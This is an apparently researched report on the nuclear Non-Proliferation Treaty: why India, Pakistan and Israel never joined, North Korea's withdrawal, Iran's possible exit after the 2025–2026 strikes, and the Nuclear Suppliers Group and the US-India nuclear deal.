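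Pakistan began enriching uranium for weapons in the mid-1970s and relied heavily on A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Pakistan*. *Hubris, Biases, and Overlearning* (Joshi, 2022) reports that Indian intelligence confirmed only in April 1979 that Pakistan had centrifuges, which greatly surprised Prime Minister Morarji Desai. Desai opposed nuclear weapons and had been trying to improve relations with Pakistan.

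Through the 1970s and 1980s Pakistan kept offering to join if India did, to accept inspection of both countries, or to make South Asia a nuclear-free zone. India refused because all these proposals left out China. The offers became less convincing as Pakistan's own programme advanced. Pakistan risked nothing by making them as long as India was certain to refuse, and it could then blame India. India never accepted, so Pakistan's sincerity was never tested.

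Pakistan exploded its own nuclear devices on 28 and 30 May 1998, less than three weeks after India's first tests that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Reiterates Pledge to Not Resume Testing*, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said he was reacting to India. Pakistan later gave a second reason for staying out of the treaty. In March 2003, *Dawn* reported that Foreign Minister Khurshid Mehmood Kasuri had told parliament that Pakistan did not intend to sign because it was a nuclear state.

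In 2007 a Pakistani foreign ministry spokeswoman made both arguments. According to JURIST's *Pakistan reaffirms rejection of nuclear weapons treaty after latest missile test* (2007), she said that Pakistan had no obligation to join since India had refused, and that nuclear arms were vital to a stable balance of power. If they are vital, India's signature alone might no longer be enough, because Pakistan's bombs offset India's much larger army as well as its bombs.

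Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its *Press Statement on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that it would support a new universal, verifiable and non-discriminatory convention on nuclear weapons, preferably negotiated at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. That body works by consensus, so Pakistan could block any text it disliked. It has long used this power to hold up talks on a ban on producing bomb material, because such a ban would preserve India's larger stocks.

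### Israel and Dimona

Israel began building a reactor and an underground reprocessing plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s with French help. The United States found out in 1960, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research. President Kennedy wanted proof, and in 1963 he warned Ben-Gurion and his successor, Levi Eshkol, that American support could suffer if the United States could not get reliable information about Dimona. American scientists visited the site roughly once a year in the 1960s, but Israeli officials controlled what they saw, and the scientists never found the reprocessing plant.

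Israel had fought its Arab neighbours in 1948, 1956 and 1967 and was small enough for an army to overrun. It could buy American weapons, but no state had signed a treaty to defend it. History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons* quotes a July 1969 memorandum by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, which described the Israelis as among the few peoples "whose survival is genuinely threatened". Kissinger wrote that this made them more likely than almost anyone else to use the bomb.

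The treaty did not limit Arab armies, which Israel feared more than an Arab bomb. Israel still had a good reason to join if, as Coe and Vaynman suggest, states join mainly to obtain the same restraint from their neighbours. Every Arab state except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had signed by the spring of 1969, according to an American memorandum reproduced by Israel National News.

Israel said, and still says, that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 the Pentagon official Paul Warnke, who was negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter jets, asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what that meant. Rabin answered that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested it nor made it known, a definition that would let Israel build an arsenal without breaking its promise. Warnke thought that possessing a weapon counted as introducing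 it.

### The understanding between Nixon and Meir

The Nixon administration debated Israel's bomb in secret through the spring and summer of 1969. Kissinger told Nixon that by the end of 1970 Israel would probably have 24 to 30 French-made missiles, ten of them with nuclear warheads, according to The Washington Times (2009). Senior Pentagon officials led the argument for pressuring Israel. They thought a nuclear Israel would make a dangerous region worse, and considered delaying delivery of the Phantom jets the United States had already agreed to sell. Almost all the senior officials agreed about the threat, according to an account reproduced in History News Network's *President Nixon Overrode Near Consensus of Senior U.S. Officials*.

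Israel would not sign the treaty, allow real inspection of Dimona, or let the United States make its supply of jets conditional on Israel giving up nuclear weapons, according to a Haaretz article quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus. Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir at the White House in September 1969. Nobody has published a record of what they agreed, and The Washington Times says no single document sets it out. Historians have reconstructed the agreement from what both governments did next.

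On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the conversation between Nixon and Meir, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, who still thought in May that they might resume. By 1975 the State Department was refusing to tell Congress that Israel certainly had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced of it. The National Security Archive, which published the documents, describes this silence as part of the understanding. Israel, in turn, was apparently to avoid testing or announcing a weapon.

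Washington had reason to avoid a public quarrel with Israel because the treaty had not yet entered into force. Cohen and Burr (2006) point out in *Israel crosses the threshold* that the treaty's ratification was still uncertain. If an American president had announced that Israel had the bomb, Egypt and others would have had a good reason to stay out. Keeping quiet protected the treaty in the short run but exempted Israel from it.

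Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. This policy gives it much of the deterrent effect of a known arsenal, while making it easier for American governments to support Israel and for Arab governments to resist calls for a bomb of their own. Signing the treaty would end the ambiguity, because Israel would have to declare its nuclear material to inspectors. Israeli officials say the treaty does not work in the Middle East, where Iraq and Libya joined and cheated. They have rarely attacked it as discriminatory.

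Egypt and Iran proposed a nuclear-free zone in the Middle East at the United Nations in 1974. Israel has accepted the idea in principle since 1980, but it wants peace, recognition by its neighbours and a regional inspection system first. Arab governments want Israel to join the treaty first, which they say would help bring peace. This disagreement contributed to the cancellation of a 2012 conference on the zone and the failure of the treaty's 2015 review conference. The United Nations has held regular meetings on a zone since 2019, but Israel and the United States have stayed away.

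### Comparing them with states that joined

The four conditions historians most often cite to explain the three refusals are a nearby rival, the lack of a reliable security guarantee, a realistic prospect of building a bomb, and an objection in principle to the treaty. Taiwan, South Korea and Sweden each met some of these conditions around 1970 and joined anyway.

| State | Main rival around 1970 | Outside protection | Bomb within reach | Objection in principle | Vote in June 1968 | Joined |
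|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | China, which had the bomb | None by treaty | Yes | Strong | Abstained | Never |
| Pakistan | India, which was close to it | Allies that did not rescue it in 1971 | No | Weak | Yes | Never |
| Israel | Arab states | American arms but no treaty | Yes | Hardly any | Yes | Never |
| Taiwan | China, which had the bomb | American defence treaty | Not yet | None | Yes (in China's seat) | 1970 |
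| South Korea | North Korea | American treaty and troops | Not yet | None | Not a UN member | 1975 |
| Sweden | The Soviet Union, which had the bomb | None, as a neutral | Yes | Strong | Yes | 1970 |

Objections in principle explain the least about which states stayed out. Sweden pressed for disarmament almost as hard as India did but signed after getting two small changes, while Israel stayed out with hardly any objection in principle. Technical ability also explains little about who refused in 1968, since Pakistan was years from a bomb and Sweden, which signed, was close to one. It mattered later, because India and Pakistan had working arsenals by the time anyone might have offered them better terms.

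India, Pakistan and Israel each had a rival they had recently fought and no reliable protector. Sweden had no protector either, but it had not fought a war since 1814. Taiwan and South Korea had rivals just as threatening but could call on American forces. They depended on that protection for their survival, and the United States could withhold it, so both gave way when it objected to their weapons work.

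Washington also had some leverage over the other three, but it had other priorities. According to Sarkar, Johnson released food aid to India month by month during a famine and tied it to economic reform and to India's criticism of the war in Vietnam. Nixon could have withheld the Phantom jets from Israel. In the 1980s Pakistan was the main route for American weapons to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and the United States kept up its aid to Pakistan while the country's enrichment plant was running. *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power* concludes that Johnson's officials cared about preventing an Indian bomb but were unwilling to take the steps needed, because they ranked South Asia low and expected India to build one anyway.

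Six countries are too few to separate these causes, and the choice of countries affects the answer. Iraq had dangerous rivals and no security guarantee when it ratified in 1969, and it later cheated. Ukraine joined in 1994 beside a much stronger neighbour, with only a weak promise of help. So having a rival and no protector does not always keep a state out, and some states that seemed to accept the treaty did not mean to comply.

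Judging whether a guarantee was reliable can also be circular. We might call Pakistan's allies unreliable because Pakistan built a bomb, and South Korea's ally reliable because South Korea did not. But South Korea also doubted its ally in the early 1970s, after Nixon withdrew an American division, and it was exploring a bomb at the time. The comparison is more useful for ruling out simple explanations, such as India's claim that the treaty's unfairness was decisive, than for measuring how much each condition mattered.

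### What would bring them in?

In December 2014 the UN General Assembly called on India, Israel and Pakistan to join the treaty immediately and without conditions, which would have required them to give up their nuclear weapons. All three voted against the resolution, as did the United States, while Britain and France abstained, according to The Hindu (2014).

India has said repeatedly that it will not join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It might well accept membership as a nuclear power, since that would recognise its arsenal, but the treaty would have to be amended, and any of several governments could block the amendment. Pakistan would object to a change that admitted only India. Many members would object to admitting both as nuclear powers, because it would reward states for building the bomb after the treaty's deadline.

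For India to join by disarming, China would probably have to disarm too, and China wants the United States and Russia to go first. Pakistan would then need India to disarm, and perhaps also a settlement over Kashmir or limits on conventional forces. An outside security guarantee would have helped more in 1967 than now, because India has since built its own deterrent. Jha's doubts about whether a protector would keep its word also apply to a promise made today.

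Whether Israel joins depends less on the five nuclear powers than on its region. It would probably need lasting peace with its neighbours, including Iran, and inspections it trusted. Because Israel has never acknowledged its weapons, it could avoid the public reversal that India and Pakistan would face. If it ever felt safe enough, it could dismantle its weapons in secret and then join, as South Africa did.

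## How did North Korea leave, and could Iran follow?

North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, first in 1993 and again in 2003. Lawyers still disagree about whether it has left. Members of Iran's parliament have prepared several withdrawal bills since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran was still a member on 23 November 2026.

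### How a state leaves

Article X requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision, but the state does not need the Security Council's approval (DW, *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?*, 2026).

The drafters took much of this clause from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They added the requirement that a withdrawing state notify the Security Council and state its reasons, which gave the Council three months to respond before the withdrawal took effect. However, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response.

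Inspections also normally end when a state leaves the treaty, because the standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state is a member. The state may then shut inspectors out of plants it built under their supervision. Older agreements covering particular items can continue. North Korea had one from 1977, but it covered only a research reactor and a small test assembly, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

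### North Korea's first notice

North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), the Soviet Union reportedly made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. Article III gave North Korea eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but it took more than six years. The IAEA caused some of the delay by first sending the wrong type of agreement. North Korea then refused to accept inspection while American nuclear weapons remained in South Korea, and the United States withdrew them in 1991. Other governments criticised North Korea at the 1990 review conference, but the treaty has no penalty for lateness. Meanwhile, North Korea was running a reactor at Yongbyon that was well suited to making plutonium.

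The agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May North Korea reported its nuclear material. It said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors sampled this plutonium and its waste at a nearly finished reprocessing plant, according to a 1993 IAEA report. One isotope of plutonium decays steadily into the element americium, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared, but the inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

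The IAEA asked to take samples at two waste sites, and North Korea refused. According to the International Peace Institute (2010), the agency's director general demanded "special inspections" on 9 February 1993, invoking a power in the safeguards agreement that the agency had never used. North Korea said, in a document circulated by the United Nations (1995), that staff had poured solution from an early plutonium experiment into the waste tank. It complained that the director general had made his demand one day after his inspectors returned to Vienna and before they had redone their calculations. That complaint has some force, but North Korea would not allow samples that could have supported its explanation.

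On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing an American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand for special inspections. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no penalties. On 11 June, after talks with American officials, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

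Article X does not mention suspending a notice of withdrawal. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, Western lawyers thought North Korea was still a full member, while North Korea claimed that it had left and had suspended its withdrawal only to permit talks. It said this special status required only enough inspection to maintain the "continuity of safeguards". In a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994), it quoted the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, as evidence that Washington had accepted this limit. The IAEA did not accept it, but the two governments were already negotiating the dispute, and the agency had little influence over the terms.

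### The Agreed Framework and the second notice

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium it had produced earlier. President Clinton's officials considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June, and on 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

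North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and reprocessing plant, and to remain in the treaty. In return, the United States promised to arrange two large power reactors of a type less suited to making weapon plutonium, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors about its past nuclear activities until much of the first reactor was built.

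The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and inspectors monitored the sealed fuel rods. But the terms were awkward for the treaty, because a member that had broken its safeguards agreement received a far more specific promise of civilian technology than Article IV gives members that comply.

The reactors fell years behind schedule. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners stopped shipping the oil. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the agency's inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

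North Korea then began reprocessing the rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. It tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, nearly four years after announcing its withdrawal.

### Why its status remained undecided

*Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff 2026) calls North Korea's exit illegal because it did not give proper notice. This is a strong argument about the date of the exit. If the 1993 notice lapsed when North Korea agreed to stay and negotiate, it needed to give a new one, which could not have taken effect before April 2003. The argument that North Korea never left is weaker, since three months passed and it did not change its mind. Some lawyers argue that a faulty notice has no effect, or that a state cannot use Article X to escape a violation it has already committed, but the article contains neither rule.

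The treaty has no court or council that could settle whether North Korea had left, and its members had reasons not to settle it themselves. Accepting the exit would appear to approve of it and would weaken the claim that North Korea's weapons broke a continuing promise. But if members insisted that it still belonged, they would have to explain why it attended no meetings and accepted no inspectors. In 2003 the chairman of a preparatory meeting kept North Korea's nameplate himself, so that it was neither on the table nor formally removed.

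The Security Council did very little before North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. The IAEA's board reported the case to it again in February 2003, and the Council discussed it in April without issuing a statement. China, North Korea's neighbour and main trading partner, preferred talks. Five days after the test, the Council unanimously passed resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the treaty. It also ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and meet the obligations of treaty members. This order was binding under the UN Charter whether or not North Korea was still a treaty member, so the legal status of its withdrawal mattered less afterwards.

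### Leaving with the technology

An American analyst warned in 1968 that a member could legally reach the point just short of a bomb and then withdraw. North Korea's exit made this danger hard to ignore, but it is not a clear example, because the Soviet Union never supplied the promised power reactors and North Korea built the Yongbyon reactor largely by itself from a published British design. Membership gave it mostly time and bargaining power. It went more than six years without full inspection and later received a valuable offer in return for staying. A country with a large inspected enrichment industry would be a clearer case, because leaving could make the whole industry available for weapons within months.

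Governments and former officials proposed ways to close this gap after 2003. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, wanted the Security Council to decide in advance what would happen if a state withdrew after the agency had found it in non-compliance. The state's plants and material would have to stay under inspection, and the Council would treat the withdrawal as a threat to peace. France and Germany, among others, proposed that a state leaving the treaty should give up or return what it had imported for peaceful use.

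In 2009 the Security Council adopted a weaker version, resolution 1887. The Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and promised to address any withdrawal notice without delay. It encouraged exporters to include in their contracts a right to take back their equipment, but did not require this. The treaty members' 2010 action plan contained no measure on withdrawal.

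Many non-aligned governments objected that Article X gives every state a sovereign right to leave, and that new conditions would amend the treaty without following its amendment procedure. They also saw little reason to accept another duty while the nuclear powers were neglecting their disarmament obligations under Article VI. Their objections were partly principled and partly meant to keep their own options open. But the right to leave also helped the treaty gain members, since West Germany and Italy had refused to make a permanent commitment.

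The practical objections are at least as serious. Nobody can ship home a reactor that has run for ten years or take back what engineers have learned, and a supplier's right of return would not cover plants a country built itself. An automatic response to withdrawal would be more useful, but the permanent members of the Security Council would have to agree in advance to punish any state that withdrew, including their friends. The United States probably would not accept that for an ally, and China showed in 2003 that it would not accept it for North Korea.

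### Iran's non-compliance and the attacks of June 2025

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970. Its dispute with the IAEA dates from 2002, when an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. A 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

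On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out the grounds:

- Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which were part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s.
- It had kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and inspectors did not know where these items went.
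- It had cleaned up locations before inspection and given explanations that the agency did not find technically credible.
- It refused to supply early design information on new nuclear plants, a duty it had accepted in 2003.

The board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to a weapon, which is different from finding that it had. The agency's statute requires the board to report such a finding to the Security Council, but the board put that off. The vote was 19 to 3, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso against and 11 abstentions, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its plant at Fordow, DW reported.

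Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. They struck nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. Inspectors had been due to see a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attack began, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). The IAEA has never visited the plant and does not know exactly where it is.

In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. On 9 September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran did not carry out the agreement. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted. When the board passed another resolution in November, Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement.

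### The withdrawal bills

Iranian lawmakers began preparing a withdrawal bill during the June 2025 attacks, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran mulls NPT exit as lawmakers draft new bill, says foreign ministry* (2025). They drafted another when sanctions returned that September. A committee spokesman, Ebrahim Rezaei, said parliament saw "no reason" to remain in the treaty, but Ghana News Agency's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025) noted that the bill was not on the agenda and would need the supreme leader's approval.

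A new war began on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and later strikes again hit nuclear sites. On 28 March Malek Shariati, a member of parliament, introduced a bill to leave the treaty, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 agreement and seek new partners for peaceful nuclear technology. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* names members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the BRICS group, which both include Russia and China, as the intended partners. The bill had the highest level of urgency, but parliament had stopped meeting in person. Flatoff notes that Iran submitted five working papers for the treaty's review conference after the war began, so it still expected to take part.

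On 10 June 2026 the IAEA's board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to deplore Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for a year. The board again postponed its report to the Security Council.

In September lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to the board that manages parliament's business, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). On 23 November a foreign ministry spokesman said Iran had not decided to leave, according to the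 Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). Sputnik also reported that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had earlier warned that Iran might leave if attacks resumed. Also on 23 November, the chairman of parliament's security committee said that lawmakers could pass a bill quickly once the state had decided, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

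Bills in Iran's parliament to leave the treaty have usually followed an attack or new sanctions, and none is known to have come to a vote. Parliament would not make the decision itself, so a bill is better evidence of the pressure on Iran's leaders than of their plans.

### Who broke the bargain first?

Supporters of withdrawal argue that membership did not protect Iran. Ebrahim Rezaei said the treaty had not shielded the country from "attacks by nuclear powers" or prevented repeated strikes on its nuclear plants. The Assembly of Experts declared that Iran could no longer trust the international institutions responsible for protecting its rights, according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. Iranian politicians also point out that Israel, which attacked Iran, has never joined the treaty.

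The treaty contains no promise to protect its members from conventional attack, and the help that the nuclear powers offered in 1968 covered only nuclear aggression. But Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a government that accepts inspectors may reasonably expect other members not to bomb the plants they inspect. The attacks also fit the wording of Article X much better than North Korea's complaint about a military exercise did.

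Governments that supported the 2025 finding reply that Iran had already broken its obligations. Australia's mission to the United Nations in Vienna told the board that this was an "unequivocal case of prolonged, serious non-compliance". The undeclared sites, which predate the attacks by many years, support this. They do not show that Iran was building a bomb in 2025, and the IAEA dated the end of the structured programme to the early 2000s. The board considers Iran's refusal to account for its uranium since the attacks a separate violation, because a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement on its own. Iran replies that revealing where its uranium is could help the next attack.

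Both sides have good evidence for their complaints, but neither complaint determines whether Iran may leave. Under Article X, Iran itself judges whether events are grave enough to justify withdrawal, and an earlier violation does not remove its right to withdraw. The violation matters more for how other governments would respond, since they would be less likely to believe that a state with unexplained nuclear material was leaving only in protest.

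### Would Iran gain by leaving?

Iran is in some ways closer to a bomb than North Korea was when it left, but it is also in more danger.

| | North Korea, January 2003 | Iran, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest bomb material | About 8,000 used fuel rods, still to reprocess | About 440 kg of uranium at 60 per cent, location unverified |
| Inspectors | Expelled the month before | No access to the bombed sites since June 2025 |
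| Findings of non-compliance | 1993 | 2005 and 2025 |
| Attacks on nuclear sites | None | 2025 and 2026 |

Iran's 440 kilograms of enriched uranium contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as its rough measure of what one bomb requires, so the stock could supply about ten bombs. Davenport thinks most of the stock probably survived the June 2025 strikes, along with some centrifuges. But Iran would still have to recover the uranium, enrich it further and make a weapon. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

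Several analysts told DW that Iran benefits more from threatening to leave than from leaving. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, expects other governments would take a withdrawal notice as a sign that Iran wanted a bomb or the option to build one. The three-month notice period would give Israel and the United States time to attack. Withdrawal could also complicate Russia's work at the Bushehr power plant. North Korea had less to fear from giving notice, partly because its artillery could have devastated Seoul, and it had no civilian nuclear trade to lose.

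Iran has also gained one of the main advantages of leaving the treaty, though it has not given notice of withdrawal. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst in Rome, told DW that by staying in while limiting inspections, Iran keeps others uncertain about its abilities and intentions. Iran told the IAEA in November that inspections could not resume until the American military threat had ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

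This makes an early formal exit unlikely, though another large attack could change that, since fear of provoking one is a main reason to stay. Iran could also copy Iraq, which remained a member after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 and moved its weapons work into secret plants. In that case, other countries would not get the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal.

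## What did staying outside the treaty cost?

In 1970, staying outside the treaty carried almost no penalty. Members could still sell a reactor to India, Pakistan or Israel as long as inspectors had access to that reactor, and no American law yet punished a country for building a bomb. The penalties grew after India's 1974 nuclear explosion and again in 1992, but in 2008 the exporting countries lifted most of them for India.

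### How India's test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The plutonium for India's 1974 explosion came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed, so inspectors had no access to the reactor and India had only promised to use it peacefully. A month after the test, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

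A committee led by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, had already listed equipment whose export would require inspection. But the list left out the knowledge needed to build that equipment. France, a major exporter, did not take part because it had refused to sign the treaty. Kissinger therefore started a new group with Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and he won them over by promising that the group would decide by consensus.

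This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first guidelines, agreed in 1975 and published in 1978, required buyers to promise not to use imports for any nuclear explosion and to accept inspection of what they bought. Sellers were to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. Britain, Canada and the United States also wanted to sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards. France refused because it did not want to link its exports to a treaty it considered discriminatory.

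Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to show how the disagreement delayed export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, but without a forum the suppliers took several years to agree on controls for particular items.

The discovery of Iraq's secret programme brought the suppliers back together. At Warsaw in 1992 they listed 67 categories of dual-use goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear supply, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. A state outside the treaty now had to open all its nuclear plants to inspection before it could buy a reactor or fuel, with exceptions for older contracts and urgent safety needs. The treaty's members endorsed the condition in 1995, according to the Nuclear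 Suppliers Group's own history.

### India's reactors

An American company had built India's first two power reactors, at Tarapur. Canada was helping with two more in Rajasthan but withdrew after the 1974 test, leaving the second unfinished. Indian engineers completed it, but it did not enter service until 1981. India then built its own versions of the Canadian design, which runs on natural uranium, so it did not have to enrich fuel for them. Most produced only about 220 megawatts, around a fifth of the output of a large modern reactor.

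India's atomic energy programme had forecast 43,500 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country had only about 2,700. Isolation accounts for only part of the gap, since nuclear programmes that were not isolated also fell far short of their 1960s forecasts, and India's own building projects were slow. The isolation was also incomplete before 1992. After the United States stopped supplying fuel for Tarapur, France supplied it instead, and China did so later.

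The more direct loss was imported uranium. India's ore is low-grade, and its mines did not keep up with its new reactors. Its reactors ran at about 90 per cent of capacity in 2002–03 but only 50 per cent in 2008–09. Running some 4,100 megawatts of capacity at 50 instead of 80 per cent loses about 11 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly 1.5 per cent of the electricity India generated at the time. With imported uranium, the reactors were back to nearly 80 per cent of capacity by 2011–12.

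These losses mattered to an electricity system with frequent power cuts, but they were a small part of the whole. They also missed the weapons programme. Making a few bombs a year takes far less uranium than running a fleet of power stations, so India could continue the weapons work while its reactors ran short.

### Sanctions after the 1998 tests

By 1998, American law required the president to punish any country other than the treaty's five nuclear powers that tested a bomb. After India and Pakistan held tests that year, President Clinton ended most economic aid, arms sales and government credit to them, and the United States opposed World Bank and International Monetary Fund loans to both countries.

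The sanctions began to weaken within two months. American farmers stood to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, so in July Congress exempted credit for food exports. That autumn it let the president waive other penalties, and he soon did, partly because Pakistan was close to defaulting on its debts. India was less exposed and raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds, mainly to Indians living abroad. President Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries on 22 September 2001, after three years and four months. The attacks on New York and Washington had taken place eleven days earlier, and he wanted Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan.

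The United States had treated Pakistan in much the same way before. It cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's uranium enrichment, restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. Pakistani leaders could reasonably conclude that the penalty would last only until the United States next needed their country.

Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the United States has not since had to sanction a friendly government for seeking nuclear weapons.

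### The American agreement with India

Four years after lifting the sanctions, Bush offered India full cooperation on civilian nuclear power. Officials wanted a closer partnership with India, but American law and the suppliers' 1992 rule blocked this cooperation. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2012) describes most of the steps that followed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announce the plan |
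| March 2006 | India presents a plan to separate its civilian and military plants |
| December 2006 | Congress allows the president to waive parts of American export law |
| July 2007 | The two governments agree on the text |
| August 2008 | The IAEA's board approves an inspection agreement with India |
| September 2008 | The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempts India from its 1992 rule |
| October 2008 | Congress approves the agreement by large majorities |
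| December 2008 | The agreement enters into force |
| May 2009 | India's inspection agreement enters into force |

Separating India's civilian and military plants was difficult because its bomb had grown out of its power programme. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) described the military work as "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". According to the Congressional Research Service, India offered eight more power reactors for inspection, which would bring the total to 14 out of a possible 22. Outlook India reported that India alone would decide the order in which it opened its civilian plants to inspection.

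India kept the other eight power reactors closed to inspectors, along with its enrichment plant, the reactors that supplied its weapons, and its experimental fast reactors, which can breed plutonium. The agreement did not limit how many bombs India could make.

*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India promised in return. India would accept an Additional Protocol for its civilian plants, follow the group's export guidelines, and not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It would also continue the halt on nuclear tests it had declared in 1998 and support talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material.

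### How the United States won the exemption

The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes in detail the suppliers' meeting in Vienna in September 2008. Any of the group's 45 members could have blocked the American draft. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led demands that trade end if India tested again, and that nobody sell it enrichment or reprocessing technology. India insisted on a "clean" exemption without either condition.

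The meeting ran a day longer than planned while Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied governments by telephone. On 5 September the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the promise not to test. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, the last holdouts, then agreed after small changes to the text. One diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" greeted the decision.

The opponents got very little on testing. The exemption is "based on" India's commitments, and New Zealand declared that a test would void it. But the text provides only for consultation if a member raises a concern. Since the group works by consensus, one government friendly to India could stop the others from ending trade. American law is stricter and requires American trade to stop after a test unless the president intervenes.

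They did better on sensitive technology. The United States was able to persuade them to drop the ban partly because the group was already negotiating a general rule that would allow sales of such technology only to treaty members. The group adopted the rule in 2011, so India can buy reactors and uranium from the group's members but not enrichment plants.

### Did the agreement bring India closer to the rules?

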